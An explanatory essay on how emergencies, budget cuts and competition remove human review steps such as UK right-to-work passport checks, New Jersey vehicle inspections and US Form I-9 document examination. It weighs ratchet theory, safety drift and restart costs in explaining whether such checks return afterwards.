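# How crises remove human checks, and whether the checks return

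## Human checks and what their return would mean

A human check is a step in a procedure at which a person must examine a case and can stop or change the outcome. A buyer in a defence ministry questions a contractor's price before signing, a clerk asks for proof of income before paying a benefit, and a moderator watches a video before a platform deletes it. Such steps take time and wages, and institutions have often dropped them during epidemics and wars, and in ordinary years when money ran short. Some of the checks returned, while others were restored in the rules but not in practice, or were replaced by software. In discussions of AI safety, "human oversight" usually means a step of the same kind, placed between a machine's output and its effect. The history of older checks is one of the few sources of evidence on what happens to such steps under strain.

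This definition of a human check is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes a supervisor who may look at a file if she has time, because she isn't required to look. It also excludes an observer who sees a mistake but has no power to delay the case.

### An employer and a passport

Suppose a café in Britain hires a waiter who holds a British passport. Before he starts, the café has to check that he may legally work. *DRAFT: Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes how. It was written to accompany a revised code that came into force on 1 October 2026, as Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) reported. If the café does the check by hand, the manager obtains the original passport, examines it in the waiter's presence, copies it, and records the date. The waiter may be present by live video, but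 the manager must have the passport itself in hand; she can't use a scan or look at the passport over video. She looks for signs of tampering and compares the photograph and date of birth with the waiter's appearance. She is expected to notice only what an untrained person reasonably could on "a careful but brief inspection".

A manager who checks a passport in person may notice that the face is wrong or the page has been altered, and then she does not hire the applicant. The check also deters fraud, because someone with a borrowed passport has to hand it over and sit there while a stranger compares him with the picture, and some people will not try. This deterrence is hard to measure because the frauds it prevents never become cases.

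The remaining function of a human check is to make someone answerable. A UK employer who carries out the prescribed check gains a "statutory excuse", a defence against the civil penalty if the worker turns out to have no right to work. Without it, the penalty can reach £45,000 per illegal worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat, according to the law firm DavidsonMorris' *Right to Work Checks*. The business is liable, not the employee who looked at the passport. In the United States, an employer must examine a new worker's papers within three business days of the hire and sign Form I-9, attesting to the examination under penalty of perjury (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025).

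Whatever replaces a human check may do some of these jobs and not others. A machine might detect forgeries better than a café manager does but leave nobody answerable for the ones it misses. Someone who signs a form without reading it is answerable for it but detects nothing. Under the British rules, an employer may hand part of the work to a registered digital verification company but is still liable to pay if the check was not done as prescribed.

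### Three pressures that remove checks

An emergency can make a check impossible or too slow to be useful. In the spring of 2020, a manager working from home could not hold a new colleague's passport, so the Home Office adjusted its rules on 30 March. The adjustments ended on 30 September 2022. When officials formally lift a check for a time, usually under an emergency power, they call it a suspension.

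Budget pressure can make a check unaffordable. In 2010 New Jersey stopped inspecting private cars for mechanical faults such as worn brakes and bald tyres. CBS News (2010) estimated the saving at about $17 million, mostly from ending 2.4 million inspections and re-inspections a year and delaying emissions tests for new cars by a year. Raymond Martinez, who ran the state's Motor Vehicle Commission, cited a lack of conclusive data on the programme's value. He added, in Automotive Fleet's *New Jersey changes vehicle inspection program*, that in "the current fiscal crisis, we cannot justify this expense".

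The third pressure comes from competitors who skip the check. The Home Office guide lists unfair competition among the harms that illegal working does to employers who comply, and until October 2026 the law itself allowed some of it. A restaurant that employed its own couriers risked the civil penalty if it failed to check them, but a delivery platform that engaged couriers as individual subcontractors did not. The penalty covers such arrangements only where the work began on or after 1 October 2026. The restaurant therefore bore the expense of a check that its rival could skip, and each extra day of paperwork gave a courier more time to sign up elsewhere.

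The emergency is the only one of these pressures that ends on its own. Offices reopen, and the reason for not holding the passport disappears, whether or not anyone then restores the check. Many writers doubt that the checks fully return. The "ratchet" is the claim that governments reverse crisis measures only in part, so that each crisis leaves a lasting change. A budget crisis is often called an emergency, but an inspection lane costs as much in a good year as in a bad one, and by the time revenue recovers the money has usually gone to something else. Competition is more persistent still and does not ease with time alone. It eases when a rule binds all the rivals, as the British extension of 2026 tries to do, or when customers start to punish firms that skip the check.

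### Five outcomes

Once the pressure has eased, or people have got used to it, a check can be in any of five conditions.

1. *Restored in practice.* A person again examines most of the cases that the check used to cover. A café that accepted scans during a lockdown goes back to handling nearly every new worker's passport.
2. *Restored with a retrospective check.* The check returns, and people also go back over the cases that went through without it. American employers had until 30 August 2023 to inspect in person the papers of workers taken on since 20 March 2020 whom they had checked only remotely, under a deadline that ICE (2023), the US immigration enforcement agency, announced that May.
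3. *Replaced.* A different check, often remote or automated, takes over. A registered company verifies the waiter's passport digitally, and the manager never touches it.
4. *Restored in law but seldom applied.* The rule is in force again, but people examine only a minority of cases. Head office once more demands the original passport, and busy branch managers go on accepting scans.
5. *Gone.* Neither the rule nor the practice returns. New Jersey still had no mechanical inspection of private cars four years after it stopped.

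The categories apply to groups of cases, and one institution can fall under two of them. The American deadline applied to a backlog of old cases. For new workers, the federal rule allows either a physical examination or an alternative procedure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has authorised. Old cases could therefore end in the second category and new ones in the third.

A procedure that replaces a human check can also still include one. When a British employer uses a digital verification company, the employer must still confirm that the photograph shows the person who will do the work. A manager can do this face to face or on a video call, which keeps a human check in the new procedure, though a more limited one. If she leaves the comparison to the company's facial recognition software instead, she may do little more than file the result.

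### Three measures

To tell these outcomes apart one needs to know whether the rule is in force, what share of cases a person examines, and what share of the errors in those cases that person catches. Call the last two the coverage and the catch rate. If errors are as common among the examined cases as among the rest, then

errors caught = total errors × coverage × catch rate.

A check can look fully restored in the rules when it has only partly returned in practice. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year, 200 of which contain an error that should stop them. An emergency suspends the check, and the rule later returns in full, but staff now review only 30% of cases and catch half of the errors in those. The 3,000 reviewed cases contain about 60 errors, and staff catch 30. Of the 170 errors that get through, 30 were in cases that staff reviewed and 140 were in cases that nobody checked.

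| Situation | Coverage | Catch rate | Errors caught, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case examined, as before the suspension | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Rule back, few cases examined | 30% | 50% | 30 |
| Rule back, few cases examined, perfect reviewer | 30% | 100% | 60 |
| Every case examined, in haste | 100% | 15% | 30 |

In the last row, a hurried reviewer who examines every case catches no more errors than a moderately careful one who examines few, so a count of cases examined can be almost as misleading as the rule book. The formula's assumption also matters. If staff pick the suspicious cases, and their 3,000 contain 120 of the errors, the same reviewer catches 60. The number of errors may also rise above 200, even if the other figures stay the same, because applicants who learn that most cases are not examined may be more willing to make claims they aren't entitled to.

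A catch rate of one half is at least plausible for comparing faces with photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on an ordinary working day. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed that student. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Their years in the job made no difference to their accuracy.

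The test in which officers caught 86% of false photographs was easier than real passport checks. The genuine photographs were only days old, and the experimenters had to choose each false one from a small and varied group of students, whereas a real impostor looks for a passport whose owner resembles him. Roughly half the photographs were false, but hardly any are at a real counter. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. Errors are even rarer in the worked example, at 2%.

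The effect of rare mismatches on performance is not settled. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes two studies that found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, though several experiments agree that people lean towards answering "same person" when nearly every pair is a match. People also check things other than faces. A clerk who compares an expiry date with a calendar presumably does better than one half. A reviewer who works from a machine's verdict may do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it enough. One experimental paper gives its finding on haste in its title, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

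Some of these measures are easier for an outsider to obtain than others. Whether a rule is in force is a matter of public record. Measuring coverage requires a count of cases, which institutions often keep but less often publish. The catch rate is the hardest to obtain because uncaught errors are not recorded. Someone has to plant known errors, as the Sydney experimenters did, or recheck a sample of passed cases more carefully than the first reviewer did. Even the reviewers may not know their own catch rate. White and colleagues observe that passport officers rarely learn whether their decisions were correct, and suggest this as a reason why experience did not help them.

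### When a check should stay off

The return of a check is not good in itself, and New Jersey may well have been right to end mechanical inspections for non-commercial vehicles. The New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission said in its 2010 annual report that most states had already concluded that the data did not justify the millions spent on mechanical inspections. Claims Journal (2014) reported an analysis by the newspaper *The Record*, which found that vehicle malfunctions were behind roughly 2% of yearly accidents, the same share as in the two years before the change. The state also kept inspections for school buses, taxis and other commercial vehicles, and the police could still ticket drivers for bald tyres.

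However, the evidence is thin. A before-and-after comparison of one state cannot separate the effect of ending inspections from the effects of other changes on its roads, and a steady share of accidents is compatible with a rise or a fall in their number. The New Jersey Legislature did not wait for better evidence, and its *Senate, No. 2090* (2010), the bill that ended the inspections, went from introduction to signature in nine days. In the Commission's annual report, the data counted against the inspections, but Martinez himself said that conclusive data were lacking. By his account, the inspections ended because nobody could show that they worked, which is different from showing that they did not. With 2.4 million inspections a year at stake, it is still defensible to require proof that they work.

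Checks also do harm. The Home Office guide warns employers against checking only the people they take for migrants, which may amount to unlawful discrimination, and the American regulation forbids employers to refuse papers that reasonably appear genuine. A reviewer who treats everyone alike will still stop some honest people. If the reviewer in the worked example rejected genuine cases at the Sydney officers' 6% rate, she would hold up about 176 honest applicants while catching 30 errors. The true figure would probably be lower, because reviewers lean towards answering "same person" when impostors are rare. Whether catching the 30 errors justifies holding up honest applicants depends on how much harm an undetected error does and how quickly a wrongly refused applicant can get the decision corrected.

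## Why a suspended check might stay off or come back

Several theories give reasons to expect that institutions will not restore only the worthwhile checks after a crisis, as they could if they knew each check's drawbacks and what it prevented. Economists and lawyers have argued over whether emergency measures end with the emergency, and safety researchers have described how precautions gradually weaken in uneventful years.

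### Higgs's ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, set out the best-known version of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government's growth in the twentieth century. He divides each crisis into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary rate until a war or depression begins, expands abruptly, and stays near its new size while the crisis lasts. Then it shrinks, and ordinary growth resumes from wherever the shrinking stopped. Government can shrink a lot in the fourth stage. The Independent Institute, a think tank where Higgs was a senior fellow, notes in its summary of the book that officials quickly dismantled much of the system of economic controls after the Second World War.

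Higgs calls the retreat incomplete only if government stays larger than it would have been had its earlier growth continued. The same test works for a check. Suppose a benefits office was examining 90% of claims when a crisis began, and the share had been falling by four percentage points a year. If the office examines 70% five years later, the crisis has had no lasting effect, because the old trend would have led to the same figure. If it examines 50%, there is a 20-point gap to explain, which counts as a ratchet only if it persists.

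Higgs also distinguishes how much a government spends from how much it controls. Hiring more soldiers at market wages raises spending, while conscription gives the government a new power over its citizens. He thinks crises produce growth in control because voters demand that officials "do something" at once and tolerate less debate about what. Officials also have a reason to hide what their response costs, and conscription helps by moving part of the cost of an army from the tax bill to the conscripts, who serve for less than they would have accepted freely.

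Some of the new powers outlast the crisis. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia for which Higgs wrote the entry on the growth of government, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Higgs accepts the familiar explanation that new agencies have employees and clients who fight to keep them, but finds it too narrow because it does not account for changes in how judges read the Constitution. His main explanation is that people learn from living under the controls. Citizens see that elections still take place and churches stay open, so they take earlier warnings less seriously. Officials get better at running the controls, while nobody gets much practice at doing things the old way.

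People can retain this learning after the agencies have gone. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs cites a biographer of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, who wrote that ambitious young Americans took the contacts and beliefs of their war service back to their law offices and classrooms, along with "a taste for power". Beliefs can also prevent the ratchet from starting. Unemployment reached 18% in the depression of 1893 to 1896, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local governments and charities.

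### The missing mechanism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American civil libertarians used a version of the ratchet theory to argue that judges should not give the president extra leeway in an emergency, because he would keep some of it afterwards. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) objected that the theory has no mechanism that would let powers rise but not fall, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of the people who consent to the changes. They found it more plausible that long-term changes in technology and population had enlarged executive power. They added that some constitutional trends, such as the growth of individual rights, may go in the opposite direction.

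Spending figures in the Econlib entry support both sides. British government spending rose from 12.7% of national output in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, and was 30% in 1937, which looks like a ratchet. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its figure barely changed between 1913 and 1920. Yet by 1980 Swedish spending had reached 60.1% of output, compared with Britain's 43%. Most of the Swedish rise came after 1960, in peacetime, so a government can evidently grow without a war.

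Higgs never said that it did, and he complains that economists treat his theory as one about spending alone when it also concerns power and beliefs. That is a fair reply, but the broader scope makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody keeps annual data on beliefs. He does offer entrenched staff and popular learning as mechanisms, but he cannot show in advance that the learning will only build support for government controls. He concedes that opponents of controls may also learn from a crisis and campaign harder afterwards, and he leaves it to historians to establish which side gained more.

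Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agreed that the evidence for ratchets was weak. He proposed instead that officials enter an emergency already wanting policies that their opponents have blocked. In his account, the emergency weakens that opposition, and the officials use public fear to rally support, often exaggerating the threat.

Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, agreed, but thought Tushnet was too gloomy about the results. They credited the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security. Emergencies also bring new information. The 2001 attacks showed that airline security had rested on the false assumption that hijackers would not be willing to die.

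On Tushnet's account, whether a suspended check returns may depend on what the agency wanted before the crisis. An agency that had long wanted to stop demanding original documents will probably treat the suspension as the reform it could not get, while one that had defended the requirement has good reason to bring it back. If the check was wasteful, the emergency may have freed people from it, so a lasting suspension doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off.

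### When the state loosens its own grip

Higgs set out to explain why governments acquire power. But many suspended checks were limits that a government had placed on firms or claimants. When it lets employers accept scanned passports, or pays a benefit without proof of income, it gives up some control. Read literally, the ratchet either doesn't cover such cases or implies that officials will soon take the control back. It applies more directly to checks that bind officials themselves. For example, suspending a rule that a government buyer must seek competing bids gives the buyer more discretion, which he may be reluctant to give up.

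The mechanisms apply here better than the conclusion does. Firms that saved money during a suspension come to support keeping it, just as the clients of a wartime agency come to support keeping the agency. People also see that nothing terrible seems to have happened, but this is weak evidence that the check was unnecessary, because the errors it would have caught go unrecorded. Higgs's point about hidden costs applies particularly well, since restoring a check adds wages to a budget that everyone can read, while the fraud it prevents doesn't appear in any budget.

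But some interests also favour restoring checks. A firm that went on checking its workers wants its rivals to bear the same expense, and inspectors want their jobs back. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025), a recent restatement of the theory, uses interests and ideas to explain why crisis measures persist. For checks on firms and claimants, these could favour either continued suspension or restoration. Using the theory to predict which will happen therefore requires first establishing who gains from the suspension and how well organised they are.

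### Drift without an emergency

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wanted to explain industrial accidents that could not be blamed on an emergency. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push practice towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the ones that save effort or money tend to survive. Safety campaigns push the other way, but people may misjudge where the safety boundary lies.

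A human check is an obvious place to save time, because it takes time in every case and makes a difference in few. A manager who glances at a passport instead of examining it saves a couple of minutes on each hire, almost always without consequence. The check can lapse this way without anyone repealing the rule. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can stage a strike just by following them exactly.

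He also explains why the people involved may not see the danger. A British ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, and he traces the accident to decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own part of the operation, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. Similarly, in an office with several checks in a row, each reviewer may relax because they assume the next one is careful.

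Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. A sample of disasters can show that drift happens, but it provides little evidence of how often companies notice and reverse it.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a subtler change, which she called the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People minimise or explain away unwelcome results until what was once a warning becomes part of normal operation. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals in earlier years and applied fixes. The shuttle kept returning from its missions, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became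 a Case Study*.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a study of NASA's decision to launch Challenger. A presidential commission had reported that NASA managers broke internal rules, and Vaughan expected to find misconduct. She closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had complied with NASA's rules. She then used an archive of more than 122,000 pages to reconstruct the agency's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, and concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who believed they were behaving properly.

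Rasmussen and Vaughan describe different kinds of damage to a check. In Rasmussen's drift, people skip or shorten reviews. In Vaughan's account of NASA, the review took place, and managers went ahead after hearing contractor engineers object on the eve of the launch that cold might affect the seals. Counting reviews would not have revealed the damage, because the change was in what reviewers accepted as a reason to stop.

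Both processes can happen without an emergency, and an expiry date cannot reverse either one, since nobody has formally suspended anything. But an emergency could speed them up, because it lets an office try in one week a shortcut that it might otherwise have reached in small steps over several years.

### The cost of starting again

A calculation shows how a check can stay off even if nobody is hiding costs or lowering standards. Let *c* be the cost of checking one case, *p* the share of cases that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that the check catches, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. The check prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L* per case, which is $12 if the error rate is 2%, the catch rate is 60% and the loss is $1,000. If the check costs $8 per case, a sensible manager keeps it.

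Now suppose a lockdown raises the cost to $20 per case, and the manager suspends the check. When the lockdown ends the running cost falls back to $8. But the reviewers have taken other jobs, so somebody must hire and train replacements and rebuild the procedure. Call this restart cost *r*, spread over the cases that the restored check will cover. The rules for the two decisions differ:

keep a running check if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

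restart a stopped check if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *r*

If *r* is $5, restoring the check costs $13 per case and prevents $12 in losses, so it stays off, even though nobody would have removed it in normal times. With these figures, a running check stays in place if the error rate is above about 1.3%, but a stopped one returns only if the rate is above about 2.2%. Between those rates, two offices with identical work can differ permanently in whether they use the check because one of them once had to close.

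The $5 restart cost per case depends on how many years the manager spreads it over. Suppose restarting the check costs $500,000 and the office handles 50,000 cases a year. That is $5 per case over two years but $2 over five, which lowers the total to $10 and makes the check worth restoring. Restoration breaks even at two and a half years. A manager who must justify the expense within a two-year budget will therefore leave the check off, while a successor with a five-year plan would restore it.

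This gap between the two rules supplies, at least for checks, the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing, but it has no inherent political direction. Once a government has paid to set up a new check during an emergency, the check will survive as long as it is worth its running cost, even if nobody would have created it in a quiet year. Restart costs therefore explain inertia in general, and they lead to lost checks only because some emergencies begin with checks being suspended.

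| Situation | Loss prevented per case | Cost per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lockdown | $12 | $8 | Check stays on |
| During the lockdown | $12 | $20 | Manager suspends it |
| Afterwards, with a $5 restart cost | $12 | $13 | Check stays off |
| Reviewers kept on, so restarting costs $2 | $12 | $10 | Check returns |
| A scandal raises the expected loss to $1,500 | $18 | $13 | Check returns |
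| Software already catches 40% of errors | $7.20 | $13 | Check stays off |

A large visible loss might bring the check back by changing the manager's estimate of the error rate. While the check is off, she cannot observe how many errors are getting through, and if she hears of none she may guess that the rate is 1%. At that rate the check prevents only $6 in losses, which is less than it costs to run, even before the cost of restarting it. A scandal corrects her guess upward, perhaps too far. It may also change who pays. If half of each loss falls on people outside the institution, a manager who counts only the institution's share sees a benefit of $6, until a court or an angry minister makes the institution answer for the whole loss.

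A cheaper substitute has a more lasting effect. Suppose software costs $2 per case and catches 40% of the errors. It prevents $8 of losses for a net gain of $6, compared with $4 for the human check in its best years. The software leaves errors in 1.2% of cases. Adding a reviewer who catches 60% of those would prevent another $7.20 of losses but cost $8 to run, so it would lose money even if restarting the human check were free. This calculation counts only detected errors, though. If people value having someone answerable for the decision, or if the reviewer's presence deters fraud, the comparison must include those benefits too.

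### What an expiry date changes

Formal changes to the law, even hasty ones, strongly tend to stay in force for years and sometimes decades, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*. If a suspension has an expiry date, though, the check returns unless someone acts, so the people who want it off must gather the votes or signatures. If that effort costs them the equivalent of $3 per case, leaving the check off costs $15, including the $12 of losses, and restoring it costs $13.

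A date known in advance can also make a check easier to restart, because an office that expects the check back in six months has reason to lend its reviewers to another department instead of dismissing them. If the reviewers have gone anyway, the office cannot easily meet the legal requirement when it returns, and the check will probably be restored in law but not much in practice. Several pandemic waivers lapsed automatically, so they are a useful test of how much automatic expiry can do on its own.

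Legislators can also renew a suspension or make it permanent. After the 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police powers to search and eavesdrop. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, reports that House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of its more controversial provisions, despite vehement objections from the president's negotiators. These provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, which forced Congress to reconsider them. Congress extended them several times while it bargained. Civil libertarians won some concessions, but Congress made most of the provisions permanent with slight changes and gave two a new expiry date in 2009.

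If the law sets no expiry date, whether a suspension ends depends largely on who must agree to end it. Under the National Emergencies Act of the 1970s, Congress could end a presidential emergency by a majority vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, and Congress amended the act in 1985. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto. In the model's terms, the ruling made the check harder to restart. This helps explain how an emergency can outlast its cause, although the Korean War emergency had done so well before the ruling.

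Courts can also end an emergency measure. *Holmes on Emergencies*, an essay on the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, attributes to him the view that whether an emergency still exists is a question of fact. On that view, a court can find that the facts have changed and end the measure, which the essay calls "ex post sunsetting". But someone has to bring a case first. A person detained by the state knows whom to sue, while the victim of a fraud that the missing check would have caught may never learn that the check existed.

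### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts predict different patterns in coverage. If Higgs's mechanisms apply to a check, coverage should drop when the crisis begins and recover only partway to its earlier trend. Rasmussen's drift should produce a slow decline in quiet years, steeper where budgets are tight. If technology is the real cause, coverage should also fall in places the crisis barely touched. To tell these accounts apart, researchers need counts of examined cases from more than one place, starting well before the crisis.

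The explanations also differ on which checks return. On Tushnet's view, the best sign that a check will stay off is a document from before the crisis in which officials ask to be rid of it. Higgs would expect even officials who once defended the check to grow used to its absence. If restart costs determine whether a check returns, officials' opinions matter less than whether the reviewers are still on the payroll, and short suspensions should end more often than long ones, whatever officials wanted.

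The restart-cost model and Vaughan's account disagree most sharply about near misses. Suppose an office discovers several frauds just in time, and none does any harm. In the restart-cost model, the manager learns that errors are more common than she thought, which should make her more inclined to restore or tighten the check. On Vaughan's account, each fraud that ends harmlessly makes the next one look more ordinary, and reviewers become less inclined to stop a case. They would still sign every file, so only a test of the catch rate would reveal the change.

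## Pandemic rule suspensions and the move of identity checks to video

In spring 2020, governments lifted many rules within a few weeks of one another, and for much the same reason. The pandemic should therefore be a good case for studying which suspended checks return, but nobody kept a full list of them.

In October 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent questionnaires to 24 major agencies. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that 23 had relaxed rules in response to the pandemic. Of those, 20 were using waivers or exemptions more often than before, and 15 were more often changing how they enforced a rule. Enforcement changes are easy to miss afterwards because the wording of the rule stays the same.

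Fifteen of the 24 agencies had finished assessing at least one of their relaxations, and ten had used an assessment in a decision, such as whether to modify a relaxation. An agency that waived fifty rules and assessed only one would count among the fifteen. Each agency also gave a single answer for all its branches, and some may have reported on the branch that had done the most. The share of relaxations assessed could therefore be far below 15 in 24.

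GAO also interviewed officials at five agencies, several of which had relaxed rules and not assessed the changes. The officials said that some of the measures were meant to be temporary and that their staff were still busy with the pandemic. Leaving a temporary measure unassessed is sensible if the measure does end. If someone later proposes to keep it, the agency has to decide without data it could have collected, as happened with the inspection of new workers' papers.

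### Which relaxations lasted

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that favours deregulation, tried to find out what happened to the loosened rules. CEI's *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* cites more than 800 loosened rules across federal, state and local government. It says nobody had compiled a full count of how many returned, and no such count seems to have appeared since.

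Even the figure of 800 is uncertain. The US health department (HHS) alone listed 382 pandemic measures in its *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery; Request for Information (RFI)* (2020), and said the list was incomplete. Any total also depends heavily on what counts as one rule. The department counted formal rule changes alongside guidance notes and promises not to penalise violations.

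CEI found that many waivers linked to emergency declarations lapsed when the emergency ended, with little debate. In 2020, for example, the Transportation Security Administration let air passengers carry a 12-ounce bottle of hand sanitiser, more than three times the usual limit for a liquid. The agency avoided months of formal rulemaking by linking the exception to the federal public health emergency, so the exception ended with the emergency on 11 May 2023.

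The outcome was different for bans on takeaway alcohol, which many states suspended to help restaurants through the lockdowns. Some states set end dates that did not depend on the emergency. Colorado's suspension was due to run until 2025, which gave restaurants and their customers several years to benefit from the change and legislators time to hear about it. Colorado made the change permanent in May 2024. By mid-2024, 29 states and the District of Columbia permanently allowed takeaway alcohol, and another five states allowed it temporarily.

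The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier argument that an expiry date helps whichever side benefits when nobody acts. But the late date may partly reflect existing support for the change, since legislators who already supported takeaway cocktails had reason to choose a distant date. Restaurants would also have lobbied for the change whatever the date was. Pennsylvania let its relaxation end in 2021 and passed a new version in 2024, so an organised interest can win even after a suspension has lapsed.

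CEI's choice of cases was also selective. In April 2020 it joined the "Never Needed" campaign, whose premise was that a rule the government could relax in a pandemic had probably never been necessary, and the cases it describes are mostly rules that the campaign disliked. The choice affects the conclusion, because suspended rules seem to come back automatically if one studies only hand sanitiser, but rarely if one studies only cocktails. Neither example is a human check, since neither involves an official examining each case and deciding whether to approve it.

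The checks in the rest of this section come from a different but equally unrepresentative sample. All of them required someone to be physically present with a person or a document. Video could readily substitute for that presence, so these checks were more likely to be replaced than, say, a warehouse search. Officials also had to issue an order to lift them, which left a public record, so the sample omits any check that an office simply stopped doing in 2020.

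### Form I-9, from deferral to video

The inspection of new workers' papers in the United States is unusually well documented. In 1986 Congress required employers to examine documents showing a new worker's identity and right to work. The requirement that the examination be physical came only from regulations, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could relax it on its own. DHS's *Optional Alternatives to the Physical Document Examination* (2023) recounts how it did so.

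On 20 March 2020 ICE, which is part of the department, announced on its website that employers could inspect the papers by video link, fax or email and defer the physical examination. They still had to meet the usual three-day deadline, keep copies, and write on Form I-9 that Covid-19 was the reason for the delay. Once normal operations resumed, they had to examine the originals in person and add a dated note to the form. The deferral covered only workplaces that were operating remotely. It was due to last 60 days, or until three business days after the national emergency ended if that came sooner.

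The deferral lasted more than three years. ICE extended it repeatedly and widened it from 1 April 2021. Someone hired into a fully remote job because of the pandemic could now put off the physical examination of documents until he began coming to the workplace regularly or the deferral ended. Meanwhile, DHS prepared a permanent change. It asked for the public's views in October 2021, proposed a rule in August 2022, and two months later extended the deferral to 31 July 2023. DHS published the final rule on 25 July, and it took effect on 1 August, the day after the deferral ended. This matches CEI's observation about end dates, except that here the agency itself used the extra time.

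Employers still had to make up the deferred examinations by 30 August 2023. E-Verify's *DHS Ends Form I-9 Requirement Flexibility* reminded them of this and added that DHS expected to publish a rule allowing remote examination. An employer with hundreds of remote workers therefore had a good reason to wait for the rule.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, an employer that had waited to do its in-person checks could clear the backlog by live video if it met three conditions. It had to have done the first inspection by video, been enrolled at the time in E-Verify, the government's online system for confirming the right to work, and opened an E-Verify case for the worker. All other employers had to handle the documents in the worker's presence. As a result, nobody ever handled the original documents of some pandemic hires. Because employers keep the forms in their own files, only an audit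 would reveal how many met the deadline.

For new hires, an employer in good standing with E-Verify may now choose video permanently. The three-day deadline still applies, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The worker sends copies of his documents, front and back, and the employer examines them to see whether they reasonably appear genuine.
2. The worker shows the same documents in a live video call, and the employer judges whether they appear genuine and belong to him.
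3. The employer ticks a box on Form I-9 to record that it used the alternative procedure.
4. The employer keeps clear copies of everything.
5. If federal officials audit the employer, it hands over the copies.

The employer must also run the worker's details through E-Verify, which compares them with DHS and Social Security records. Under this replacement, a person still examines every case and can stop it, losing only the chance to handle the document.

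### "An equivalent level of security"

The 2023 rule lets the Secretary of Homeland Security authorise an alternative to physical examination of documents as a pilot programme, as a temporary measure in a declared emergency, or after finding that it offers an "equivalent level of security". DHS used the third option. A commenter objected that the first two do not require such a finding, and DHS replied that it would keep similar considerations in mind in another emergency.

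After critics said the requirement that an alternative be equivalent was vague, DHS expanded it. An alternative can now qualify either for its measured results, such as error or fraud rates, or for its capacity to confirm certain documents or information. DHS stated that its video procedure qualified on the second ground. The department could therefore judge the procedure secure based on its design, without first measuring how often it failed.

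In the notice that set up the video procedure, *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023), DHS acknowledged that it lacked data comparing fraud or error under video with those under physical inspection. It also could not tell whether either had changed during the three years of pandemic deferral. Even good data from those years would have been hard to apply, because the emergency rules had allowed faxes and emails and had not required E-Verify. DHS still said it was confident that the new procedure was at least as secure as physical inspection.

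DHS argued that the added safeguards make up for what video loses. It conceded that remote examination alone doesn't let an employer feel the card stock or see holograms and microprinting as clearly as holding the card does. To compensate, it required E-Verify, training in spotting fraud, copies of every document and a live call. Many employers who inspect documents by hand have none of these safeguards, and compared with that, the new procedure may well be better.

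The comparison looks different for an employer that was already using E-Verify. Before 2023, it already had the database check and the training, and had to copy passports and green cards. If it switches to video, it gains copies of the remaining documents, such as driving licences, but no longer handles any documents physically. Nobody has real detection rates, but suppose that a manager holding the documents spots 30 of every 100 false ones, a manager on video spots 20, and E-Verify independently rejects half.

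| Employer | False documents caught before, of 100 | Caught after moving to video |
|---|---|---|
| New to E-Verify | 30 | 60 |
| Already in E-Verify | 65 | 60 |

The new procedure catches twice as much as the old one at the first employer and slightly less at the second. DHS offered it to both employers, although only the first comparison supports a finding that the two procedures are equivalent.

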